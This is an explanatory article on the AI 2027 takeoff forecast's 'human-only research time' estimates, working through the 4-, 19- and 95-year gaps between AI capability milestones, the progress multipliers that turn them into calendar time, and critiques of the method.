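# Human-only research time between takeoff milestones in the AI 2027 takeoff model

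## What human-only research time means

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI systems go from matching people at some important kind of work to far surpassing them at nearly everything. Human-only research time measures how much research that progress requires. It is the number of years human researchers would need to get from one level of AI ability to the next if no AI did any of the research and their computing power never grew. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated it for three successive gaps between an AI that outclasses the best programmers and superintelligence. Their median estimates were 4, 19 and 95 years, but they expected all of this research to take about one calendar year with AI help.

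The 95-year figure alone will make the forecast seem cautious, while a reader who sees only the one-year figure may not realize that it is based on more than a century of hypothetical human work.

### The supplement and its authors

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong competition record. In April 2025, they and three co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by that December. Five supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, explain the reasoning behind the scenario. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the scenario's prose, remarked in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers seemed to have missed the supplements.

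*Takeoff Forecast* is one of the five, but the story was not generated from it. In a later podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that changing the speed of events would have required a large rewrite. The takeoff work influenced the spacing of the milestones and otherwise mainly documents the authors' reasoning. The story and the forecast therefore differ slightly, with superintelligence arriving in December 2027 in the story and in April 2028 at the forecast's median.

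Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is conditional on a superhuman coder existing in March 2027, the month given in the scenario. A separate supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when such a system will actually arrive, with overall medians of 2030 (Lifland) and 2028 (Jurkovic). The condition affects the size of the gaps between milestones as well as their dates. Lifland told AXRP that an early superhuman coder would be a sign that AI progress needs fewer inputs than one might fear, and that the later steps probably need fewer too. The human-only estimates therefore assume that AI progress has already been fast, and cannot simply be applied to a superhuman coder that arrives in 2040.

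That world is still plausible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that they all expect a superhuman AI researcher, the milestone after the coder, in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They now define this milestone more loosely, as an AI workforce that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, and no longer include the thirtyfold requirements described below.

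Kokotajlo chose some of the parameters and Lifland chose others, because they lacked the time to estimate each one independently. They describe the forecast as closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's, though both found the overall distributions plausible. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo had ideas for some of the human-only years, which Lifland then roughly extrapolated to the later milestones. He thought the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask about human-only years at all. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

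### The four milestones

The size of each gap depends on where exactly the authors place its two ends.

| Milestone | Ability | Speed and number |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the coding tasks of AI research, such as implementing experiments, at the level of the company's top coder. It need not be able to think up or rank the experiments. | 30 times the top coder's speed, with 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, on 5% of the company's computing budget |
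| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the choice of experiments. | The same advantages |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the best human AI researcher by twice the margin, in log terms, by which that person exceeds the company's median researcher. | The same advantages |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Has a comparable lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task. | No separate figure; the authors describe ASI as roughly an SAR for every cognitive task |

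Thirty times the speed means that the AI finishes a task in a thirtieth of the time, regardless of how fast it writes or "thinks". Only the mental work counts, so an AI can still qualify if it has to wait for an experiment to finish. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a leading company to use for automated research by then. The head count is the staff the company would have had under 2025 projections with no automation, so cutting staff doesn't bring the milestone closer.

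Suppose the best researcher at the company does work worth three times the median researcher's. An SIAR must be ahead of the best researcher by twice that gap. On a log scale, doubling the gap means squaring the ratio, so an SIAR is worth nine of the best researchers, or 27 median ones, not counting its speed and its copies. On an ordinary scale, the bar would be much lower. The best researcher is two units ahead of the median, so the AI would be four units ahead of the best, and at seven units it would be only a little over twice as good. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses logs on the grounds that they better fit the actual spread of researchers' abilities. In a small survey of AI company staff, the median ratio for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments was 3.25, the square of which is about 10.6.

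The definition is confusing where it places the AI "2 doublings more" above the best researcher. Read literally, this would make the AI twelve times as good in the example, but the takeoff model's arithmetic uses the squared ratio.

The ASI definition also changes the human baseline. It uses the median professional in a whole field, while the SIAR definition uses the median researcher at one highly selective company, so the human gap that the AI has to double is wider for ASI.

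### The thought experiment

The human-only time from SC to SAR is the number of years OpenBrain's staff would need, after training a superhuman coder (SC), to turn it into a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) if they had to do all the research themselves. They could study the coder but not use it for research. They would have only the chips they already had, the number of researchers would stay fixed, and they could not use more computation to train a new system than they used to train the coder. The later gaps are defined the same way, with the next starting from an SAR and the last from an SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland mean their estimates to include the slowdown that occurs as easy improvements run out.

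AI researchers need AI systems to experiment on, so the rules allow AIs a "static role". Researchers may experiment on existing models, use them to generate synthetic training data, or train a new model to imitate an old one's outputs (distillation). They may not let an AI propose, prioritize or carry out experiments, or improve the training process. The purpose is to isolate the work that human researchers now do, so an AI may serve only as material or as a component in a process that people designed.

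This line is hard to draw, and the supplement describes its own clarifications as inelegant. A superhuman coder would presumably generate better training data than any 2024 model, so the humans benefit from having it even though they can't use its research skills. A shorter version of the rule elsewhere in the supplement bars only AIs from after 2024, which seems to let the researchers keep their older coding assistants. These issues are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but they make "human-only" a convention rather than a literal description of people working without AI.

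### Human-only years and calendar years

A human-only year is a quantity of work, more like a person-hour than a date. In Lifland's example on AXRP, a gap of three human-only years takes three-fifths of a calendar year if AI makes research go five times as fast. The speedup is always measured against unaided humans at the same stage of progress. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an outside guide to the scenario, stresses in a footnote that the story's 2,500-fold speedup is relative to what humans alone would manage in that future, not to today's pace. If humans alone would by then be making almost no progress, even an enormous multiple of their speed might look unremarkable to us.

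A human-only year also contains less progress than a recent calendar year. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, the computation used to train a model, and the thought experiment excludes that half. Four human-only years would therefore produce much less progress than the last four years did, even before new ideas become harder to find.

The timelines supplement uses a similar unit that is easy to confuse with human-only time. In one of their two methods, Lifland and Jurkovic measure the distance to a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Those months include the hardware growth of 2024, and they end at the superhuman coder, where human-only time begins.

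Human-only research time is hypothetical, since nobody expects a company with a superhuman coder to leave it idle. Research at a human-only pace is also becoming harder to observe. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, treated the current rate of progress as equal to the human-only rate. It then dropped this approximation because it estimated that AI had begun to speed up research noticeably. The closest record of human-only research comes from before that change, but it doesn't meet all the conditions of the definition because hardware was growing quickly at the time.

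### Why two questions, and why only software

The AI 2027 takeoff model estimates human-only research time and the AI speed multiplier separately instead of guessing the calendar time directly. This separates two changes that happen together during a takeoff: each milestone is harder to reach than the last, and each makes research faster. The human-only years include all the diminishing returns. The speed multiplier leaves them out, since it compares research with and without AI at a single point in the takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that this makes it legitimate to combine the two numbers, because they compare like with like. The drawback is that someone has to make estimates about a situation that has never occurred, such as a century of research by people barred from using AI, their best tool.

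Kokotajlo and Lifland leave out hardware partly because a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production, whereas a better algorithm can go into the next training run almost at once. If AI progress is going to speed itself up within months, it will do so mainly through software. The restriction is also partly a matter of convenience, since they list growth in computing power among the things they had no time to model. With frozen hardware, the human researchers need more years, and the calendar forecast is slower than one that let the company keep buying chips. The successor to this forecast, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), does include growing computing power.

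### Where the concept strains

Humans may be unable to make some discoveries without AI, however long they work. Kokotajlo and Lifland say AIs will eventually find things that human civilization never could have, much as humans have found things that chimpanzees never could. The human-only time for such a discovery is infinite, and so is the multiplier of the AI that makes it. Kokotajlo and Lifland are unsure how to handle this but suggest reading a huge multiplier, such as 1,000,000, as a loose average over domains where AIs are 1,000 times as fast as humans, domains where the factor is much higher, and domains where it is infinite. This can't be a literal average, because a single infinite term would make it infinite, and they put "averages out" in quotation marks. The human-only time between two milestones is finite only if humans could reach the later one without discoveries that are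 impossible for them.

That requirement is weaker than it sounds, because human-only time counts the years people would need to build a system, not to equal it. Elsewhere in the supplement, the authors remark that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never match the best chess engines, yet human programmers built those engines in decades. A system with abilities far above the human range can therefore have a modest human-only time. The concept breaks down only if designing the system requires an insight that no human could have. That seems unlikely between SC and SAR, where the target is the level of the best living researcher. It is a serious possibility between SIAR and ASI, where a median of 95 years assumes that humans would, more likely than not, succeed in building ASI.

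The gap between two milestones can also be zero. Coding is part of AI research, so a superhuman coder (SC) cannot arrive later than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), but the two can arrive together if coding is the last research skill that AI masters. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this a 15% chance, citing people's poor record at predicting which skills will be hard to automate. In that case, the human-only time from SC to SAR is zero, and there is no work for a multiplier to speed up. The median of 4 years applies to the other 85% of cases. Even if the first gap is zero, humans or AIs would still have to get from the level of the best human researcher to a level far above it.

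## How the three gaps were estimated

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first gap by judgment, then worked out the other two largely from it, with a formula for diminishing returns.

| Gap | Median human-only time | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 4 years, with a separate 15% chance of zero | 1.5 to 10 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
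| SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |

An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance of a lower value and a 10% chance of a higher one. The top of the interval is about seven times the bottom for the first gap, 165 times for the second and more than 400,000 times for the third. The median for the first gap is about 3.4 years, including the cases where the gap is zero.

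### From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

A superhuman coder can carry out experiments but may be poor at choosing them. How long humans would need to add the missing skills depends on why the coder lacks them, so Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four possible reasons.

| What the coder lacks | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
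| Training environments that need no more computation than the coder's did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Training environments that need substantially more computation | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| The solution to a scientific problem | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The argument for a gap of zero starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things people find easy are very hard for machines, and vice versa. Research skill might therefore be no harder for machines than coding. The coder's abilities might also generalize to the rest of research. Or great engineers and great scientists may share habits of planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

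More likely, the coder's training never taught it to do research. Humans would then have to build new training environments, which are sets of tasks with some way of scoring the AI's attempts. The tasks might include managing a team of superhuman coders to replicate a paper, predicting an experiment's result before it runs, and naming the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months using training data that ends before them. The results are hard to score. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this could be a huge obstacle, but note that coding has the same problem, since there is no answer key for whether a program does what a manager wanted. Whatever worked for the coder might work for the researcher with some tinkering.

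If the new environments need no more computation than the old ones, the humans only have to design, build and test them, so this case has the shortest nonzero estimate. But learning to do research might require practice on projects that take large teams of agents the equivalent of years, rather than the months the coder's projects took. With a fixed supply of chips, the humans could not run this training until better algorithms reduced the computation it needs.

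The remaining 30% is for obstacles that new environments would not remove. Scientists have to learn from little data, which may depend more on an AI's architecture and learning algorithm than on what it practices. Research is also harder to evaluate than code, perhaps so much harder that it requires new training methods. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that solving such a problem would take years but not decades, because game-playing AI went from AlphaGo to EfficientZero in "about a decade". The gap was closer to six years. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, appeared in 2021. The smaller gap supports a shorter estimate, but the field also gained much more computing power and many researchers in those years, and the humans in the thought experiment would get neither.

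The assumption that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027 also affects this estimate, because Kokotajlo and Lifland think most barriers that could keep an SAR out of reach in 2027 would have prevented the coder as well.

The AI 2027 takeoff model approximates the three nonzero cases with a single lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Its median is 4 years and its 90th percentile is 10. The model reuses this estimate for the second gap but gives the 90th percentile as 20. Mixing the three cases directly gives a 90th percentile of roughly 12, so 10 is the better summary. The error makes little difference to the first gap but probably a large one to the second.

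### From superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher

An SIAR has to double the best researcher's lead over the median one, so the second gap is a longer version of an earlier step, from an AI as good as the median researcher (an "automated median researcher") to an SAR. Given some assumptions about diminishing returns, one could calculate how much research the second gap requires from how much the earlier step took.

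Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the value of researchers' work within the company follows a lognormal distribution, so multiplying that value by a given factor always moves a researcher the same distance along the scale. They also assume, following a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, that each doubling of the research stock (all the research effort accumulated so far) multiplies the value of an AI's research labor by a fixed factor. These assumptions imply that getting from SAR to SIAR takes twice as many doublings of the stock as getting from the automated median researcher to SAR.

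Let S be the stock when the automated median researcher arrives, and x the human-only years from there to an SAR. During those years the stock grows by a factor of (S + x)/S. Twice as many doublings means growth by the square of that factor, so the years from SAR to SIAR are:

(S + x) × ((S + x)/S)² − (S + x)

The takeoff model sets S at 10, meaning that all AI research up to about early 2027 amounts to ten years of work at the 2025 pace. The median for x is 5 years, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years.

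| x (years) | Stock at SAR | Stock at SIAR | Years from SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 33.75 | 18.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 25 | 35 | 428.75 | 394 |

At the median, the stock grows by half on the way to SAR, from 10 to 15, and must then grow by a factor of 2.25, to 33.75. The second increase takes 18.75 years, which the forecast rounds to 19. If research never got harder, twice as much progress would take twice as long, or 10 years, so diminishing returns account for nearly half of the estimate.

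They also explain the wide interval, because the gap is only slightly longer than 2x when x is small compared with S, but grows much faster than x when x is large. A 25-fold range in x therefore becomes a 170-fold range in the gap. The forecast's upper limit is 380 years, not 394, but random sampling in the simulation could explain a difference that small.

The returns parameter r, the number of doublings in the value of AI labor per doubling of the stock, does not appear in the formula. A higher r implies more progress in the earlier period, but the progress required in the later period is then larger in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. The calculation only requires r to stay constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to fall, but consider the effect small over short periods. That is questionable, because the fall depends on how much research accumulates rather than how much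 time passes, and the stock more than doubles during this gap. If r were half as high after SAR as before it, the median gap would be about 61 years.

The estimate of x depends on the first gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the 4 years from SC to SAR and added the time between the automated median researcher and SC. They expected this time to be at most three calendar months, because an AI that codes superbly can match the median researcher overall even with somewhat worse research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments). They then converted 0 to 3 calendar months into 0 to 3 human-only years, reasoning that a superhuman coder makes research five times as fast. But five times three months is 15 months, so the range should be 0 to 1.25 years. The error matters little, since lowering x from 5 to 4.6, for example, shortens the second gap from 19 years to about 17.

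The confusion between 10 and 20 years matters more. The upper limit of 25 for x seems to come from adding a few years to 20. Starting from 10 instead would put that limit between 10 and 13, and the upper limit of the second gap between 60 and 100 years.

The takeoff model fixes the stock, S, at 10 for simplicity rather than giving it an interval. The median gap would be 30 years if S were 5, and 14 years if S were 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland also doubt that researchers' abilities are lognormal at the low end, because the company hires only people above some cutoff. Salaries suggest that its worst researcher is closer to the median than its best one is. That hardly affects this gap, which depends on the distance between the median and the best.

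FutureSearch, a forecasting company, provided an outside estimate. *AI 2027* credits four of its forecasters, Tom Liptay, Finn Hambly, Sergio Abriola and Tolga Bilge, and three forecasts went into the figure for this gap. Assuming an SAR in 2027, their combined median was 11.5 human-only years, with a range of 1.75 to 27. The formula gives the same median if x is about 3.6, so the two estimates disagree only modestly about the typical case. They disagree much more about slow cases, where the forecasters' upper limit is 27 years and the formula's is 380. Three forecasters can't settle which is right, but their range suggests that the long tail comes more from the formula than from a common expectation that progress might take centuries.

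### From superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence

To estimate the last gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland call the distance from SAR to SIAR a "jump" and ask how many more jumps it would take to reach ASI.

Part of the distance comes from a change in the human baseline. The gap that an ASI has to double starts from the median professional in the whole field instead of the median researcher at one company. If the field's median professional were only as good as the company's worst researcher, and the worst researcher were as far below the company's median as the best is above it, this change would add exactly one jump. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median professional is a bit better than that, so they count a bit less than one.

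Another of their guesses, elsewhere in the supplement, implies a longer distance. They suggest that the median researcher at a leading company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. With the survey's ratio of 3.25 between a company's best and median researchers, the change of baseline alone requires between 0.9 and almost 2 jumps.

The remaining distance is from AI research to all other cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland count this as about half a jump, because they expect most of the skills to transfer. That makes about 1.25 jumps in total, which they raise to 1.5, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. They explain the increase by saying that r "will be increasing", but they probably meant "decreasing", because higher returns would make progress easier and they say elsewhere that they expect r to fall.

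At the median, one jump multiplied the research stock by 2.25, from 15 to 33.75. The time for another 1.5 jumps is therefore 33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75, or about 80 years. The simulation's median is 95 years. The two figures can differ because putting the median of each input into a formula does not generally produce the median output. With 1.25 jumps, the same calculation gives 59 years.

The upper limit reaches a million years because the formula combines two uncertain inputs and uses one of them, the number of jumps, as an exponent. If x is 15 and the last gap takes 5 jumps, the formula gives about 1.5 million years. Neither value is extreme, since the forecast gives roughly a one-in-five chance that x is above 15 and a one-in-six chance that the gap takes more than 5 jumps. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper limit is probably too high, though they find it conceivable that software progress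 would slow dramatically before ASI if training compute never grew. In practice, a gap of a million years for a fixed staff means that software research alone would not reach ASI.

### Chained guesses and the planning fallacy

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), software engineer Steve Newman praised the work as thorough but objected that the forecast is a series of guesses, most of which depend on earlier ones. Newman argued that errors accumulate in such a chain, whereas when forecasters estimate the same quantity in several ways, one method can expose an error in another. Confidence in the final result should therefore be substantially lower than confidence in any single step. Newman's example was the last gap, where both the division into two parts and the size of each part are guesses.

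If the first gap were 8 years instead of 4, x would be about 9, the second gap would grow from 19 years to about 50, and the third would grow from 80 to about 400. The wide intervals allow for some of this sensitivity because they reflect uncertainty about x and the number of jumps, but not about the size of the research stock, whether r is constant, or the form of the model.

A reader commenting on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* separately complained that the half jump from AI research to everything else was under-argued for something so important to the conclusion. Lifland replied that the skills of an AI that can carry out long research projects in varied situations should transfer well to other domains, and that an AI that learns from very little data could pick up any missing knowledge quickly. He conceded that the supplement does not justify the step thoroughly and said he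 and Kokotajlo hadn't got around to it.

Newman also cited Hofstadter's law, which says that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Newman argued that building ASI would be extremely complex, and that anyone who divides it into a few milestones is likely to overlook difficulties. A member of the AI 2027 team called this a reasonable criticism, at least to the extent that their forecasting resembled planning, because planners tend to be too optimistic. Another commenter agreed that the law applies to the human-only times but said that these "are actually quite long". In a third reply, a team member said they had expected artificial general intelligence around 2060 three years earlier and now expected it around 2031, so allowing for more delay would have made the old forecast worse.

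Kokotajlo had given a different defense in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion. Ege Erdil argued that Kokotajlo's forecast left very little room for Hofstadter's law, and Kokotajlo answered that the law is inappropriate for extrapolating trends, since nobody expects Moore's law to slow down because of the planning fallacy. That defense does not cover the human-only gaps, which are judgments about what a project would require, not extrapolations of a trend. The length of the estimates only partly answers the objection, because four years is not long for a problem that might need new science, and much of the length of the later gaps comes from a formula that starts from those four years. Past forecasts that underestimated the speed of AI progress are better evidence, though they concern progress with growing hardware.

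Critics disagree about whether the estimates are too short or too long. Newman (posting as snewman) called 1.5 to 10 years "unreasonably short" for the first gap if an SAR must master everything that goes into producing better models, including work far from a machine learning specialist's training. A commenter replied that the definition does include all this. The commenter also thought the human-only times were somewhat too long overall and the speed multipliers too high, so takeoff would probably be somewhat slower than forecast. Newman found that "quite plausible". Both views could be right if the estimate for the first gap is too short and those for the later gaps are too long.

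Surveys could help settle such disagreements, but Lifland acknowledged to AXRP that it is hard to know what to ask. For the speed multipliers, he and Kokotajlo could use surveys that asked researchers how much slower their work would go with a tenth of the computing power, or how much better the best person at their company is than the median. Researchers can answer those questions at least partly from experience. The gaps are harder to ask about because no researcher has spent two decades trying to improve a superhuman AI researcher without its help.

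## How human-only years become calendar time

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If the multiplier is 5, a company using its AI gets as much done in one week as it would in five weeks without any AI from after 2024. Neither version of the company gets significantly more computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland give each milestone a single multiplier.

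| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | 5 | A list of ways in which abundant coding labor would speed up research |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | Surveys of researchers, adjusted by judgment |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250 | A survey figure for the difference in research taste between a company's best and median researchers |
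| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 | A rough extrapolation from the SIAR |

### Where the multipliers come from

A superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast, but research as a whole would speed up much less, because someone would still have to wait for experiments, interpret results and decide what to try next. If coding took half of researchers' time and nothing else changed, the pace would only double. Coding would have to take about 80% of their time for research to speed up fivefold.

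Kokotajlo and Lifland reach 5 by arguing that a company would use its chips differently if code took little time to write. Suppose a team has a fifth of the company's computing power. Giving it all of the computing power today might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often sit idle while people wrote code. With superhuman coders, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished and might go five times as fast, so the company would have reason to concentrate computing power on its most urgent project. They guess that this flexibility alone would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

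Running smaller experiments contributes a factor of 1.2 to 2, and catching bugs and stopping failed runs early contributes another 1.2 to 2. More elaborate experiments contribute 1.1 to 1.5, and a factor of 0.8 to 1 accounts for blind spots that identical copies would share. The product is 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. This estimate is then lowered to 5.

They also tried this method on the superhuman AI researcher and got a multiplier of 417. This felt too high to them, so they relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. If multiplying separately guessed factors overshoots by a factor of 17 for the researcher, it may overshoot for the coder too. There is some evidence that this method overshoots. In 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar scenario. Their estimates for individual factors multiplied to about 14, while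 their direct estimates of the total averaged about 5.

The method that gave 26 starts with a hypothetical in which every researcher works 30 times as fast and so has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading companies, whose work depends more on computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7, though their formula gives 26%, which would make it almost 8. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and roughly halved the result for lack of diversity.

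The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25, higher than the 4 they had expected. Since a real company already has some of its best people, they used the square root, 2.5, as the gain from making everyone as good as the best.

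The method that gave 24 uses the 2024 interviews. The five employees imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, working 30 times as fast, and estimated overall speedups from 1.5 to 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average of 5, because the question covered all AI progress and about half of that comes from growing computing power, then multiplied the result by the same 2.5.

They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods use the 2.5 from the same eight people and only the first includes the penalty for lack of diversity. Applying that penalty to the second would reduce its estimate from 24 to about 12. In a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland said that a larger, unpublished survey had given results similar to the earlier ones, though it was done more quickly and its definitions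 may have confused more people.

For the SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland used only the survey's figure for research taste, 3.25, because they expect the choice of experiments to be the main limit once AI does all the work. An SIAR is two such steps above an SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. This assumes that improving taste far beyond the human range keeps speeding up research. They argue that human research taste shows no sign of leveling off near the top, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the best researcher alive were already at the limit. If the multiplier never rose above 25, the last two gaps would take about four and a half years at their median lengths.

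The final step matters much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the jump in ability from SIAR to ASI about 1.25 times as large as the jump from SAR to SIAR, which would imply a further increase in the multiplier of about 18-fold. They reduced this to 8-fold because they expect returns to research to fall, which gives ASI a multiplier of 2,000. Using 18-fold instead would shorten the last gap by only about two weeks.

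### The conversion formula

The multiplier rises as research progresses from one milestone to the next. The supplement describes the interpolation only as exponential, which most naturally means that the multiplier grows by the same percentage with every human-only year of research completed. Halfway from SC to SAR, for example, it would be about 11 instead of 15. Each small piece of research takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up the pieces for a gap of H human-only years, during which the multiplier rises from m₀ to m₁, gives the calendar time:

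H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

For the first gap, H is 3.4 human-only years after including the 15% chance that it is zero, so the gap lasts 3.4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.34 calendar years.

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Average speedup | Calendar years (formula) | Calendar years (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 3.4 | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
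| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 594 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The formula is a reconstruction, but it matches the published medians, which is good evidence that it describes the simulation. If the multiplier instead rose exponentially with calendar time, the three gaps would take 0.27, 0.19 and 0.11 years, which fits the medians noticeably worse. The supplement's upper limit of 56 calendar years for the second gap is probably a misprint, because the formula converts 380 human-only years to about 5.9 calendar years. The smaller number is consistent with the supplement's summary, in which the SIAR arrives by 2034 at the 90th percentile.

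On AXRP, Lifland gave an example in which three human-only years take 0.6 years at five times the speed. His example leaves out the rise in the multiplier, which reduces the time to 0.3 years. However, the exact shape of the rise has a limited effect on the total. If each multiplier stayed at its starting value until the next milestone, the three gaps would take 1.8 years altogether instead of 0.8.

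### Why the forecast is longer than the sum of its parts

The three median gaps add up to about 0.8 years, but the simulation's median date for ASI is April 2028, about 1.1 years after the superhuman coder. Both figures can be right because, when distributions are skewed, the median of the total generally doesn't equal the sum of the medians. Each gap can be at most a few months shorter than its median but years or centuries longer, so one very long gap is enough to make a run of the simulation slow.

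Under the published distributions, the second gap has a little over a one-in-four chance of requiring more than 64 human-only years, enough to take more than a calendar year. The last gap has roughly a one-in-three chance of taking more than a calendar year. As a result, the median date for ASI is five months after the median date for the SIAR, even though the median gap between them is two months. The long tail of gap lengths also puts the 90th percentile for ASI beyond 2100.

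Lifland told AXRP about the same effect in his more recent forecasts. His median dates for fully automated coding and for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything were about three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was about 1.25 years.

### Which human-only years matter most

An extra human-only year adds 36 days to the forecast in the first gap, about six days in the second, and about 15 hours in the last. A one-year error in the estimate for the first gap therefore shifts the forecast about 60 times as much as the same error in the last.

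At the medians, the first gap contains only 3% of the human-only years but takes more than 40% of the calendar time. Doubling the 3.4-year estimate for the first gap would add four months, not counting its effect on the later gaps. Doubling the 95-year estimate for the last gap, which looks like the boldest part of the forecast, would add only two months. The last gap can still take most of the calendar time if its estimate is too low by orders of magnitude, as it is in the slowest runs.

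### What the simulation leaves out

Jurkovic and Lifland say in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the page that accompanies the code, that they lacked the time to include growth in training compute or uncertainty about the multipliers. Growing compute would make takeoff faster. Uncertainty about the multipliers could make it much faster or much slower. If the first gap is exactly 3.4 human-only years, it takes eight months with both multipliers at the low ends of their 90% intervals (3.4 for the coder and 8 for the researcher) and about six weeks with both at the high ends (10 and 139). The simulation treats both multipliers as known, so its range for the first gap reflects only uncertainty about how much research is needed.

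FutureSearch's forecasters, who supplied the outside estimates for the second gap, seem to have expected much lower multipliers. Their median for SAR to SIAR was 11.5 human-only years, compared with 19 in the takeoff model, but they expected the gap to last one calendar year, with a range of 0.1 to 2.1 years. With the model's multipliers, 11.5 human-only years would take about two months.

Dividing one of their medians by the other gives an average speedup of 11.5, compared with 64 in the model. If their multiplier also rose tenfold during this gap, it would have started at about 4.5, which is close to what Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a mere superhuman coder. This inference is rough because the two medians may come from different forecasters. FutureSearch also expected the first gap to take longer, with a median of 0.55 years from four forecasters. The outside forecasters thought the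 second gap needed less research, but they still expected a slower takeoff because they expected a smaller speedup.

### Comparing like with like

The takeoff model can divide human-only years by a multiplier because both refer to the same stage of diminishing returns. The timelines model, which separately forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, wrongly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast as it does today, indefinitely. It did not account for the easy discoveries that researchers would already have used up. Lifland explained the mistake to AXRP with an extreme case. An AI might do research a million times as fast as humans but make very little progress because algorithms were already almost as efficient as they could be. The same AI would transform research if someone brought it back to the present.

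According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the replacement for both forecasts, the team had not realized it was making this assumption. Correcting it, along with lowering the speedup expected from AIs less capable than a superhuman coder, moved the coder's predicted arrival about two years later. The well-known critique by the blogger titotal also concerns the forecast of the coder's arrival, not the takeoff model.

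The takeoff model avoids the error by definition, but its evidence doesn't fully match that definition. The surveys covered research at today's companies, whereas the model requires an estimate of how much AI would help at a much later stage, when the remaining problems may be different in kind. For example, research might by then depend more on large experiments, which would lower the multiplier, or more on clever ideas, which would raise it.

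### Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objected that the multipliers are unrealistically large. Amdahl's law states that the part of a process you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If 1% of the work still takes as long as before, the whole process can become at most 100 times as fast. For a 2,000-fold speedup, that share can be at most 0.05%. Newman pointed out that AI research also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and he thought it unlikely that AI would speed up all of this work so much.

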